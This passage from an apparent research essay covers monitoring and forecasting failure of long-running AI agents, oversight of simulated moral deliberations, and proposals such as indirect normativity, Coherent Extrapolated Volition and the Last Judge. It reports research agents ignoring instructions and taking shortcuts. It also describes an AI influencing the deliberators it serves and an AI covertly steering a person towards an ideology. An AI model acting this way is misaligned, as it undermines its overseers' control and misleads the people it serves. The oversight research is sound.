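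In this example w is 0.18. With hundreds of tasks it is close to zero, because nearly every pair comes from different tasks. In two collections of coding runs, w was below 0.07%. When w is this small, the pooled score barely reflects whether a predictor can tell a good attempt from a bad one on the same task.

The test used 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. A "difficulty oracle", which uses each model's failure rate on each task but no information from the current run, scored 0.945 when all tasks were pooled and 0.500 when runs were compared within the same task. A predictor that used the content of the runs had a much lower pooled score, but it did pick up some information about individual attempts as they progressed.

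| Turns the predictor saw | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| None (difficulty oracle) | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The later rows leave out short runs, but the within-task score also rose among runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.51 at one turn to 0.60 at ten. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score stayed at about 0.50 from 2 to 20 turns.

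Predictors from other research groups did no better early on. EarlyEval, a system for ending test runs early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had acted, but its within-task score after one step was between 0.49 and 0.52. Classifiers trained on activations averaged 0.51 over the first ten turns. For one of the two models in that test, the data rule out a score much above 0.55 but not a weaker signal.

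The reanalysis also describes a similar result for reasoning problems, from Bulut's *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026). A classifier that read a model's activations predicted correct answers well across different problems, but the main version's accuracy fell almost to chance when comparing attempts at the same problem. A version that Bulut adjusted afterwards found a modest signal later in the reasoning.

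### Knowing how long the run will be

The point at which researchers cut a run can also inflate a predictor's score. If the predictor is given 20 turns and told that they are a quarter of the run, the total length can be calculated as 80 turns. Length often goes with failure, but nobody knows the final length while the run is still going.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* tests how the choice of cutoff affects a rebuilt version of Automata, a published predictor. The rebuilt predictor scored 0.63 when each run was cut a quarter of the way through, and 0.57 when runs were cut at a fixed number of turns that showed it about as much. Using only the final length of each run scored 0.61.

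Li and colleagues also cut their runs at fractions of the final length. An agent's confidence carries little direct information about length, so the leak is probably smaller in their study, and removing it would make the midpoint scores worse.

### Whether the results conflict

AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.50 look incompatible, especially since both studies compare runs of the same task. The table shows what each study measured.

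| Study | Runs compared | How much the predictor saw | Finished runs of the same task to learn from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Different tasks | Half the run | None | Up to 0.60 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Different tasks | One round | None | Up to 0.86 |
| Pan and colleagues | Different tasks | Every prefix | None | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| Gill and colleagues | Same task | The whole run | About 33 | 0.77 to 0.95 |
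| *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* | Same task | The first few turns | None | 0.50 to 0.55 |

Gill and colleagues' predictor saw how the runs ended, and the last actions can reveal the outcome, so its high scores don't contradict the reanalysis. For medical diagnosis, the researchers removed the final step from one of their methods because that step contained the answer.

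Seeing the end of a run can explain at most part of the difference, because the reanalysis reached a within-task AUROC of only 0.66 in one of the coding collections even with complete runs. Gill and colleagues also had dozens of labelled attempts at the same task. A classifier can learn from these that, for example, runs that issue a refund before checking the policy tend to fail on that task. A predictor that wasn't trained on the task has to rely on general signs such as repeated errors. The type of work probably matters too, since a coding agent's success may depend on details of the code that leave little trace in the log.

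Ruan and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the reanalysis, which found almost nothing in early activations. Their scores compare runs from different tasks, so the activations may mostly have shown which tasks were hard. They kept the test tasks out of training, which prevents a classifier from memorising tasks but not from recognising difficult kinds of task. On the other hand, their models were much smaller and their runs much shorter. More than a third of the runs ended within two rounds, so one round could be a large part of a run. They made four or eight attempts at each task, so they could still calculate the within-task score, which would show whether the activations predict anything besides task difficulty.

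Stopping a run on a hopeless task saves tokens without losing any successes, even if the signal reflects only task difficulty. But in that case, a developer could have saved even more by not starting the run.

Differences in task difficulty may also explain some of the better early scores in coding. Li and colleagues pooled runs of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and a wide spread of difficulty would raise the AUROC even if the predictions did not reflect how a particular attempt was going.

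The studies disagree about stronger models. In the reanalysis, failures were harder to foresee the more capable the agent was. Across 17 models, capability and within-task AUROC correlated at −0.66. AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model's runs, but 0.44 and 0.49 for those of the two strongest. A plausible reason is that weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as looping, while strong ones make subtle errors in work that looks competent.

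Li and colleagues found no such pattern. The most successful of their five models, Kimi K2.6, also had the most informative confidence at the midpoint (0.67), but this evidence is weak because it comes from only five models and pooled scores. None of these studies followed an agent for anywhere near 40 hours.

### When a warning makes things worse

A good predictor helps only if the overseer's response does more good than harm. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) had a second model interrupt an agent when it predicted that the agent would fail. The second model predicted failure well on recorded runs, but its interruptions could lower the agent's success rate.

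In one example, the agent had to name a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Without interruptions, it immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo". After three interruptions, it became less certain and answered in Chinese characters instead of the required English spelling. In one set of runs, interruptions turned 11 successes into failures and 7 failures into successes. In another, the average success rate was 18.9% without interruptions and between 8.9% and 14.5% with them, depending on the version used. The tests were probably small, since every individual result is a multiple of 1/30.

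Interrupting flagged runs helps only if it rescues more failures than it spoils successes. In the example of 100 runs, the rule flagged 38 failures and 18 successes. If interrupting a successful run spoils it half the time, the overseer loses 9 successes and must rescue 9 of the 38 flagged failures, almost a quarter, to make up for them.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show that responding better to a predicted failure can improve results. They trained a small monitor, with 0.6 billion parameters, to watch agents fix bugs in real software, using final outcomes and how many of the required tests the code passed along the way. When the monitor predicts failure, the system ends the run and starts another with the same model.

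The system raised the share of bugs that Qwen3.6-27B fixed from 66.6% to 71.8%, with thresholds set to flag 25% of runs that would have succeeded. A cold restart, which starts from scratch, reached only 66.8%. The alarm alone therefore added almost nothing, and the gain came from how the second attempt began. Wang and colleagues point out that a failing run may still contain useful edits.

The monitor's timing also fits the reanalysis, because it raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, when the within-task signal is weakest. It worked with three other agent models without retraining.

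*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers, such as a retry, fixes the failure. A fair test gives every method the same number of attempts. Otherwise a useless alarm can look effective just because it gives the agent a second try.

### Spending, retrying and stopping

The evidence is strongest for using predictions to divide effort between tasks. The reanalysis replayed recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many of 500 tasks an agent solved. With 2 million tokens, the agent solved 53 when it took the tasks in turn. It solved 162 when it began with tasks that another model had often solved with few tokens and updated its estimates as it went. A policy given every task's true success rate solved 173.

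Those figures somewhat overstate how well the policy would work in practice, because it knew the average cost of each task in advance. It also needs another model's record on the same or similar tasks. A developer with a thousand bugs to fix will often have such a record, but there won't be one for a single new research question.

There is also good evidence for retrying after completion, at least for research questions, where a failed attempt changes nothing in the world. The AUROC of 0.85 for final confidence is pooled, so it may partly reflect question difficulty, but retries also improved accuracy directly. The overseer needs the time and money for a second run, which is easier to manage when the first took a few dozen searches than when it took 40 hours and $10,000.

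Stopping a run midway has the weakest support. In the replays, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* added a predictor that could stop runs after five turns, but this didn't increase the number of tasks solved. With a budget of 10 million tokens, a simulated predictor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to increase that number, and with 5 million it needed 0.93. Real predictors achieve 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. In another collection of runs, even a perfect predictor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

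These thresholds apply to coding tasks, to stops after five turns, and to an overseer who wants as many solved tasks as possible for her money. Stopping later requires less foresight, and a developer who has dozens of finished runs of the same task may well have enough data to predict failure. The thresholds also don't apply to stopping a run because it is doing harm.

The research agent at hour 8 is close to the worst case for a predictor because it is a capable model, is a fifth of the way through a task nobody has attempted before, and can still change direction many times. A risk score at step 20 would mostly reflect how hard the task is, which the overseer could have estimated before the run began. A specific fault she can check, such as the doubtful measurement at step 17, gives her better grounds for acting at this point.

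## How well people foresee distant results

The early part of a run does little to help automated predictors estimate a capable agent's chances of success. Experienced people might do better. Researchers could test this by showing people the first 20 steps of many runs, asking for the chance of success, and letting every run finish, but a limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did so. The available evidence is indirect and comes from people who intervened in running agents, and from experts who judged research ideas or political developments long before anyone knew the results.

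### Stepping in while an agent works

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes 400 web tasks that real users completed with an agent. The agents took 2,748 steps and the users 1,476, about a third of the total. The researchers marked each point where a user paused the agent or took over, and trained models to predict those points. People rated agents that used these predictions 36.8% more useful than agents without them. But the labels only show when users stepped in, not whether the run would have failed otherwise, so they don't distinguish needless interruptions from necessary ones.

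Two smaller projects also examine the decision to take over. In *MILE* (2025), ten people could take control of a robot whenever they liked, and the researchers modelled when they would. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) tests whether a summary of an agent's behaviour helps a person decide when to take control. The first results were promising, but the researchers had not yet tried the summaries in realistic settings.

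Researchers can't easily check whether people step in at the right moments, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed when users take over, and 70 of another 100 succeed when users leave them alone. The users may have made things worse, or they may have taken over runs that were already in trouble and rescued some of them. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes intervening at random moments, which makes cases with and without an intervention comparable. Researchers can then estimate how much a rule for stepping in improves the outcome over never stepping in. If an overseer marked the steps at which she would have intervened, a developer could in principle evaluate her judgement the same way.

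### Research ideas before and after the work

A written research idea is a project at step 0. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether experts' ratings of such ideas hold up once someone has done the research. It used 43 ideas about language technology, 19 from human experts and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers had already rated the ideas without knowing whether a human or the agent had written them.

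Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who had three months to carry it out and write a short paper. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the idea. Scores in the table are out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
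| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores also fell significantly more. The final difference isn't significant when each idea counts once, so it is safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead than that they were worse.

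The researchers don't seem to have caused the drop by changing the AI ideas or working less carefully on them. Si and colleagues allowed changes only to experimental details, such as the choice of data. Reviewers gave the two groups almost the same marks for faithfulness to the original idea and for the quality of the code. The main change was that reviewers of finished projects could see experimental results. They always considered those results, while reviewers who read ideas often speculated, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

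Selection may help explain why the AI ideas fell further. The agent began with 4,000 candidates per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The winner of such a tournament tends to look better than it is, like the best of 100 prefixes. The study was not designed to test this explanation.

Si and colleagues found that scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. The average scores of the human ideas barely changed on three of the four measures, but a stable average doesn't show that reviewers could tell good ideas from bad ones. If reviewers rate every idea 5, and half turn out to deserve a 3 and half a 7, the average is exactly right but the ratings are useless for choosing. Noisy ratings of so few ideas could hide some foresight, but an overseer shouldn't commit a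 large budget based on a proposal's score.

### Choosing between two ideas

People might find it easier to say which of two ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from published papers and asked which would win on more of the paper's benchmarks. Their 25 experts, five for each of five topics, spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement.

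The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Wen and colleagues' system, a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and let search older papers, was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic gave 27 (60.0%), but they picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would average about 69%.

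Forty-five pairs are too few to show whether the system predicts better than the experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 64% for the experts and from 50% to 78% for the system. The pairs also came from a subset that Wen and colleagues describe as challenging, so experts might do better on ordinary ones. The system's 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that some results are predictable.

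A system like this could score well because the results were in its training data or turned up in its searches. To prevent that, every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, the search tool returned only papers from before that date, and the descriptions of the ideas left out their results. Human checkers corrected the test set over four rounds, and the share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%. The system also scored 63.6% on unpublished projects from an earlier study of AI-generated ideas.

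Published papers usually report that their own new method wins, so a predictor could do well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't mislead it much. The experts were easier to mislead, and often preferred the more mathematically complex idea in pairs where it did worse.

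Models without the special training, including o3, scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. This slightly understates the models' performance, because the test presented each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would score only 25%. Newer models may need less help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies similar training to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

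### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Benchmark results arrive within months, but *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power. In 1997 they also estimated the chance of each of 40 possible border changes and secessions. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 did in 1997, some of them specialists.

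The measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The base-rate columns show the score for giving every case the overall frequency of change. This comparison is demanding because it uses the frequencies that actually occurred, which nobody knew at the time.

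| Years ahead | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: non-specialists | Nuclear: specialists | Borders: base rate | Borders: non-specialists | Borders: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasting errors grew with the horizon for both borders and nuclear weapons, and about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Part of that growth came from the questions, since more countries change in 25 years than in five and even the base rate scores worse. Comparing the forecasters with the base rate separates this effect from any decline in their foresight. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years but only about 12% lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was two thirds lower than the base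 rate's at 10 years and half lower at 25.

Specialists therefore had a lasting advantage in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not in forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because the science behind building a bomb is better understood than the politics of borders. Specialists gave higher chances than the others to the nuclear declarations that happened within 25 years (an average of 72% against 52%) and lower chances to those that did not (9% against 13%), so their advantage didn't come simply from raising more alarms.

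This is encouraging for long forecasts, but the evidence is narrow. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving questions on which forecasters had a chance of success. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends heavily on three countries. The statistical tests also treat the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for a country as separate cases, although a nuclear test in the first five years decides all three.

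### Two research runs that ended in rejection

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case to the research agent in the example. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on controlling a language model's personality traits and the other on detecting when a model for tabular data has become unreliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

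The agents did all the research engineering without help, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, objecting to badly chosen data and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but their objections were specific. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same weaknesses.

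Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They knew how the agents worked but not the research questions. The median estimate was 30%, and answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Two rejections are weak evidence about whether 30% was right, because two independent runs with that chance would both fail 49% of the time. Ten of the twelve collaborators correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but nine of eleven wrongly expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

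The intermediate outputs did contain signs of trouble. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested six approaches on small or artificial data sets and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work. An AI reviewer that the agents consulted rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made.

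It is unclear whether an overseer would have foreseen the rejections from these signs. Kirgis and colleagues studied the logs knowing how the runs had ended, and nobody made a forecast from a partial log. Good researchers also abandon ideas on the first day, and there were no successful runs for comparison. The AI reviewer was never given a good paper from these agents, so it may recognise bad work or may reject everything. A different reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

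Seeing the fault might not have been enough to correct it either, because Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents after earlier trials to spend longer exploring, and the agents ignored the instruction. Still, an overseer at hour 8 can check how well the agents tested each idea they abandoned. She doesn't have to predict the outcome to see that an agent has dropped a promising idea after one small experiment.

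### When feedback can train a judge

People learn to forecast when they judge many similar cases and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who forecasts the chance of rain every evening gets hundreds of results a year. Tetlock and colleagues expected expertise to improve forecasts only to the extent that experts get this kind of feedback, but their study didn't test this by varying the feedback.

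In the system that Wen and colleagues built, training on the outcomes of 6,000 pairs of ideas raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%. Those outcomes were cheap only because others had already done the experiments. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for an idea that took 103 hours. At that price, testing both ideas in 6,000 pairs would cost about $32 million before computing costs.

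An overseer of research agents would struggle to get enough feedback even to learn how good her judgement is. If she can pick the better of two runs 60% of the time, she needs about 200 comparisons for an 80% chance of showing that she does better than guessing. At two comparisons a week, that takes nearly two years, and each result arrives six months after the judgement, so she would be judging different agents by the time she had all the results.

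A developer who stops every run she expects to fail can find out which of her optimistic forecasts were wrong, but never which of her pessimistic ones were. She can fix this by letting a random sample of those runs finish, excluding any that threaten to do harm.

### Averages, base rates and recorded forecasts

Averaging several people's forecasts is the remedy with the best long-range evidence. In the study of nuclear weapons and borders, the average of enough forecasts beat both the base rate and most individual forecasters at every horizon, and averaging helped most at 25 years. When forecasts differ, their average is guaranteed a better Brier score than the individual forecasts get on average. If two people give an event chances of 20% and 60% and it happens, their scores are 0.64 and 0.16, or 0.40 on average, while their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. Beating most individual forecasters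 is more impressive, because averaging doesn't guarantee it.

Combining opinions can't create knowledge that nobody has. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, but if they are all guessing, their majority is right only half the time. In the study of paired ideas, experts agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins, so the experts had little shared insight for a vote to combine.

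Base rates are a sensible starting point, especially where nobody has shown skill at forecasting. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic indicators one to five years ahead had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past frequencies. For the research agent, the nearest base rate is OpenAI's estimate that its agents complete 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agent's task is probably harder, so an overseer might start with a chance below 35% that it finishes the task, and a lower chance still that it produces a method engineers use.

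Forecasters should check that their forecasts for different periods are consistent. If the risk is 20% in each five-year period, the risk over 25 years is 67%, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. Most forecasters who gave at least a 10% risk over five years raised it too little for longer periods.

Forecasts can be scored later if they are recorded and precise. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to judge, and that the data needed to check others may no longer exist. A forecaster who writes "This method looks promising" could instead write "There is a 20% chance that a team will be using this method on a model ten times larger within six months", which can be scored. According to Tetlock and colleagues, training improves forecasts by 8% to 12% and selecting the best forecasters by 25% to 40%, but both figures come from short-range questions,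 and nobody has shown that the gains hold for forecasts that span decades.

A record of a forecast should include the reasons as well as the number. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons in ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of building a bomb. The other reverses the two figures. Two reviewers of the research agent could disagree in the same way. One might give a 90% chance that the 1% gain is real and a 20% chance that a real gain carries over to larger models, while the other reverses those figures. Both would give the distant outcome an 18% chance, but four hours of repeated measurements would provide evidence about which reviewer is closer on whether the gain is real.

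## Inspecting a long simulated deliberation before it ends

Four hours of repeated measurements can give good evidence about whether a research agent's gain is real, but an overseer has no such check for a simulated deliberation about what people should value. Suppose a thousand simulated people argue for the equivalent of 500 years, and by year 100 most think sending children to school is seriously wrong. No later event will show whether they are right, and an overseer who inspects the simulation at year 100 has no finished deliberations with known outcomes to learn from.

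Some researchers have nevertheless proposed that an AI should pursue whatever such a deliberation concludes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general approach *indirect normativity*. According to EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, it means specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. It is attractive because nobody knows how to specify the values directly. People can recognise a breed of dog without being able to explain how, but *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that they don't even agree that they know how to act ethically.

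### A goal defined by a person's eventual conclusion

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) made the idea precise. It starts with a mathematical model of one person's mind, detailed enough to determine how she would respond to anything she saw. It places her in a simulated environment with an extremely powerful computer, which she can use to study, run experiments and create simulated colleagues. She can think for as long as she likes before settling on a way to score how good any outcome is. The AI's goal is to achieve the highest score.

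In symbols, the AI maximises E[U(w)], where w is a way the world could turn out, U(w) is how good the person would judge it after all that reflection, and E is the average over everything the AI is unsure about, including her conclusions. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* also considers a goal of this form. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70% chance she would value plan A at 10 and a 30% chance she would value it at −100. Plan A is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 on average, so the AI should prefer a plan that she would certainly value at 5.

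Designers could in this way leave the hardest philosophical questions to someone with much more time to answer them. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, his definition gave the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

### Why nobody can read the answer first

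The rules of chess determine the result of perfect play, but nobody has worked it out. A strong player can still be fairly confident that it is a draw. Similarly, Christiano's definition is in effect a program that would produce the answer if someone ran it for an extraordinarily long time, and the AI has to reason about the answer without running the program to the end.

An overseer can't check the final conclusion of a long simulated deliberation before it ends. She could look at a prediction of it, but nobody has a clear standard for when an approximate prediction of something that long is good enough. If she had a working model of the person being simulated, she could also run the first part of the deliberation. That would probably show the person planning, building tools and choosing colleagues, long before reaching any conclusions about what to value.

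Inspection could also interfere with the deliberation. If the simulated people study the AI that will act on their answer, the AI may gain some influence over them, and it would benefit if they chose a goal that is easy to achieve. One reply is to let the simulation accept no outside input. An overseer would then have to read without asking questions, because any question would become part of what the simulated people think about.

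### What humanity would want if it knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes consulting all of humanity instead of one person. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured for longer in each other's company. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would want box B if he knew.

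The AI would act where these predicted wishes agree, though a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to track how unpredictable a wish is, how far it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing.

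He doesn't intend the result to be a permanent government. The predicted wishes of humanity can replace the whole procedure, so a mistake by the programmers need not last. But the replacement depends on the same prediction, which may not correct itself if it is badly wrong.

### What the Last Judge sees and may do

Yudkowsky therefore considers letting the programmers look at the predicted outcome before they set the AI irrevocably in motion. They could also appoint a *Last Judge*, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to examine it on everyone's behalf. The judge would answer only 1 or 0, and the AI would not go ahead without a 1. She couldn't edit the outcome or attach conditions. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Of the four decisions open to an overseer, the judge could make only two, to continue or to stop, and the programmers wouldn't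 learn from a 0 what was wrong.

The judge would see a forecast, perhaps a fairly abstract one. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can simulate people perfectly, and that a very detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. He imagines the AI being 99% confident that 78% to 82% of humanity would agree on a proposition. A judge could read that forecast without learning how people would come to agree. Yudkowsky also worries that avoiding simulations detailed enough to be conscious could systematically bias the forecast.

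He wants some check because he thinks designers shouldn't trust anything until they have seen that it works better than they do. He also warns that if only 20% of people turn out to care about being kind, the other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. He calls this a real possibility but won't try to prevent it with a list of rights, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong, so the judge's veto would be the remaining protection.

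Yudkowsky begins his case for limiting the veto by imagining an American from 1800 who sees the America of 2000. He suggests that interracial marriage would disgust even most abolitionists, and that some might wonder whether ending slavery had been a good idea if it led there. A judge with their views might have vetoed a much better future. Yudkowsky thinks any good distant future is guaranteed to contain something that would horrify us.

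He also thinks that a judge who could edit the outcome would be taking over the world. To test his rules, he imagines what he would want from programmers whose ideology he abhors. He would want them not to check whether humanity had adopted their religion, so he thinks he should accept the same limit.

Repeated vetoes would let the programmers steer the outcome again. If they can reject one result and try another method, choosing among n results gives them log₂(n) bits of influence over the future. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, or 1.6 bits, and considers sixteen tries, or 4 bits, far too many. A judge who could make 100 independent yes-or-no amendments would have 100 bits.

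Yudkowsky did not decide whether a Last Judge is necessary, and he warned that it would be hard to set one up safely. He was clearer that the public shouldn't see the AI's reasoning once the AI is running. People might stop working out moral questions for themselves and ask the AI what they would eventually conclude, and then the AI could only predict that people would ask the AI.

### A chain of successors

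Christiano returned to the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center. The report is mainly about getting an AI to reveal what it knows, for instance that someone has tampered with a camera. It also suggests using such answers to define a goal.

In this version, people today judge only possible near futures, by whether they would be safe in them and able to go on deliberating. They choose one and leave the harder questions to their successors there, who judge the next step in the same way. A much later successor eventually says what the AI should do with everything it has gained, and the AI aims to be able to do it.

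Christiano changed the 2012 definition for two reasons. First, a powerful AI might be unable to reason about anything so abstract, whereas any AI that can gain power should already be good at predicting people and events. Second, the person in the 2012 definition would be very unlike anyone who exists, so she might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The people in the chain are supposed to resemble those who will actually live in the world the AI brings about. Ideally, none of them could tell that they were helping to define a goal.

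The chain makes each judgement easier but requires many of them. Suppose people hand over to their successors once a day for ten years, and each handover has an independent 0.1% chance of going irreversibly wrong. The chance that all 3,650 go well is only 2.6%. Raising it to 90% would require a risk below about 1 in 35,000 at each handover. The prospects are better if later people can repair earlier mistakes, so whether they would report those mistakes matters a great deal.

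People in a possible future may have a motive to hide that the AI has served them badly. If they say so, the AI will aim for a different future, in which they never exist. Someone who realises that her society took a wrong turn generations ago might therefore say that all is well. Christiano acknowledged that he didn't know how to deal with this.

### Learning or corruption

The overseer who finds the verdict against schools at year 100 faces the same difficulty as the judge from 1800. The simulated people may have noticed a harm that we overlook. Yudkowsky lists sending children to school among the ordinary practices that later generations might consider crimes. But a charismatic faction may also have taken over the discussion in year 60.

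Her shock at a conclusion is poor evidence of whether the deliberation was sound or corrupted. Suppose that 70 of 100 deliberations are sound and 30 are corrupted, and that the conclusions shock her in 60% of the sound ones and 80% of the corrupted ones.

| | Shocks the overseer | Does not shock her |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (70) | 42 | 28 |
| Corrupted (30) | 24 | 6 |

Of the 66 deliberations that shock her, 24 (36%) are corrupted, only slightly above the 30% she started with. If she vetoes all 66, she loses 42 sound deliberations to stop 24 corrupted ones. She is also left mostly with conclusions she could have accepted beforehand, which defeats the purpose of 500 years of thought.

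The rule does even more harm if corrupted groups become good at pleasing outsiders, as in siren worlds. Suppose only 6 of the 30 corrupted deliberations now shock her. Then only 12.5% of the conclusions that shock her come from corrupted groups, while 46% of the deliberations she approves are corrupted.

Yudkowsky suggested letting conclusions that we can't evaluate prevent actions more easily than they cause them. If there is an 80% chance that our distant successors will value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, we shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but we probably should stop people from destroying it. An overseer could treat the verdict on schools similarly, keeping schools open but avoiding commitments that would make schooling permanent. Yudkowsky had doubts about building this rule into the starting procedure, because it could make a bad procedure too hard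 to replace.

### Reasons a present judge can follow

An overseer could ask how the group reached a conclusion instead of just reacting to it. The diamond is an easy case because one fact explains the change, and anyone can check that fact by opening the box. In a harder example of Yudkowsky's, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Someone who can see that Fred's hatred weakened, and that he already wanted to be rid of it, has good grounds for calling the change an improvement.

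The overseer could apply this to the verdict on schools. If the simulated people rely on a claim that schooling damages children's health, she can look for evidence outside the simulation. If they have changed what they count as harm, she has to judge the argument itself, which is hard when the argument is long. If she has a 95% chance of assessing each of 20 steps correctly, and her errors are independent, she has only a 36% chance of getting them all right. Some sound conclusions may also take years of education to understand, so requiring that she be able to follow the reasons would exclude them.

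An argument can also persuade her without being sound. Someone could instruct an AI to befriend a person over several years and lead them towards an ideology while avoiding anything that looks like manipulation. Each conversation might look like an ordinary discussion of ethics. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that defending people against this may require solving *metaphilosophy*, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. He thinks this could take decades at least.

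An overseer can at least test how easily she is persuaded. She could have two copies of the group argue for opposite conclusions and present each case to a different panel of people like her. If both panels are convinced, her finding an argument convincing is weak evidence that it is sound.

### Agreement between separate deliberations

If the verdict on schools depended on one faction's luck in year 60, most other runs of the same deliberation should reach a different verdict. Twenty runs that agree are therefore good evidence that the verdict wasn't an accident. They don't rule out a bias in the model of the people, because it would affect every run.

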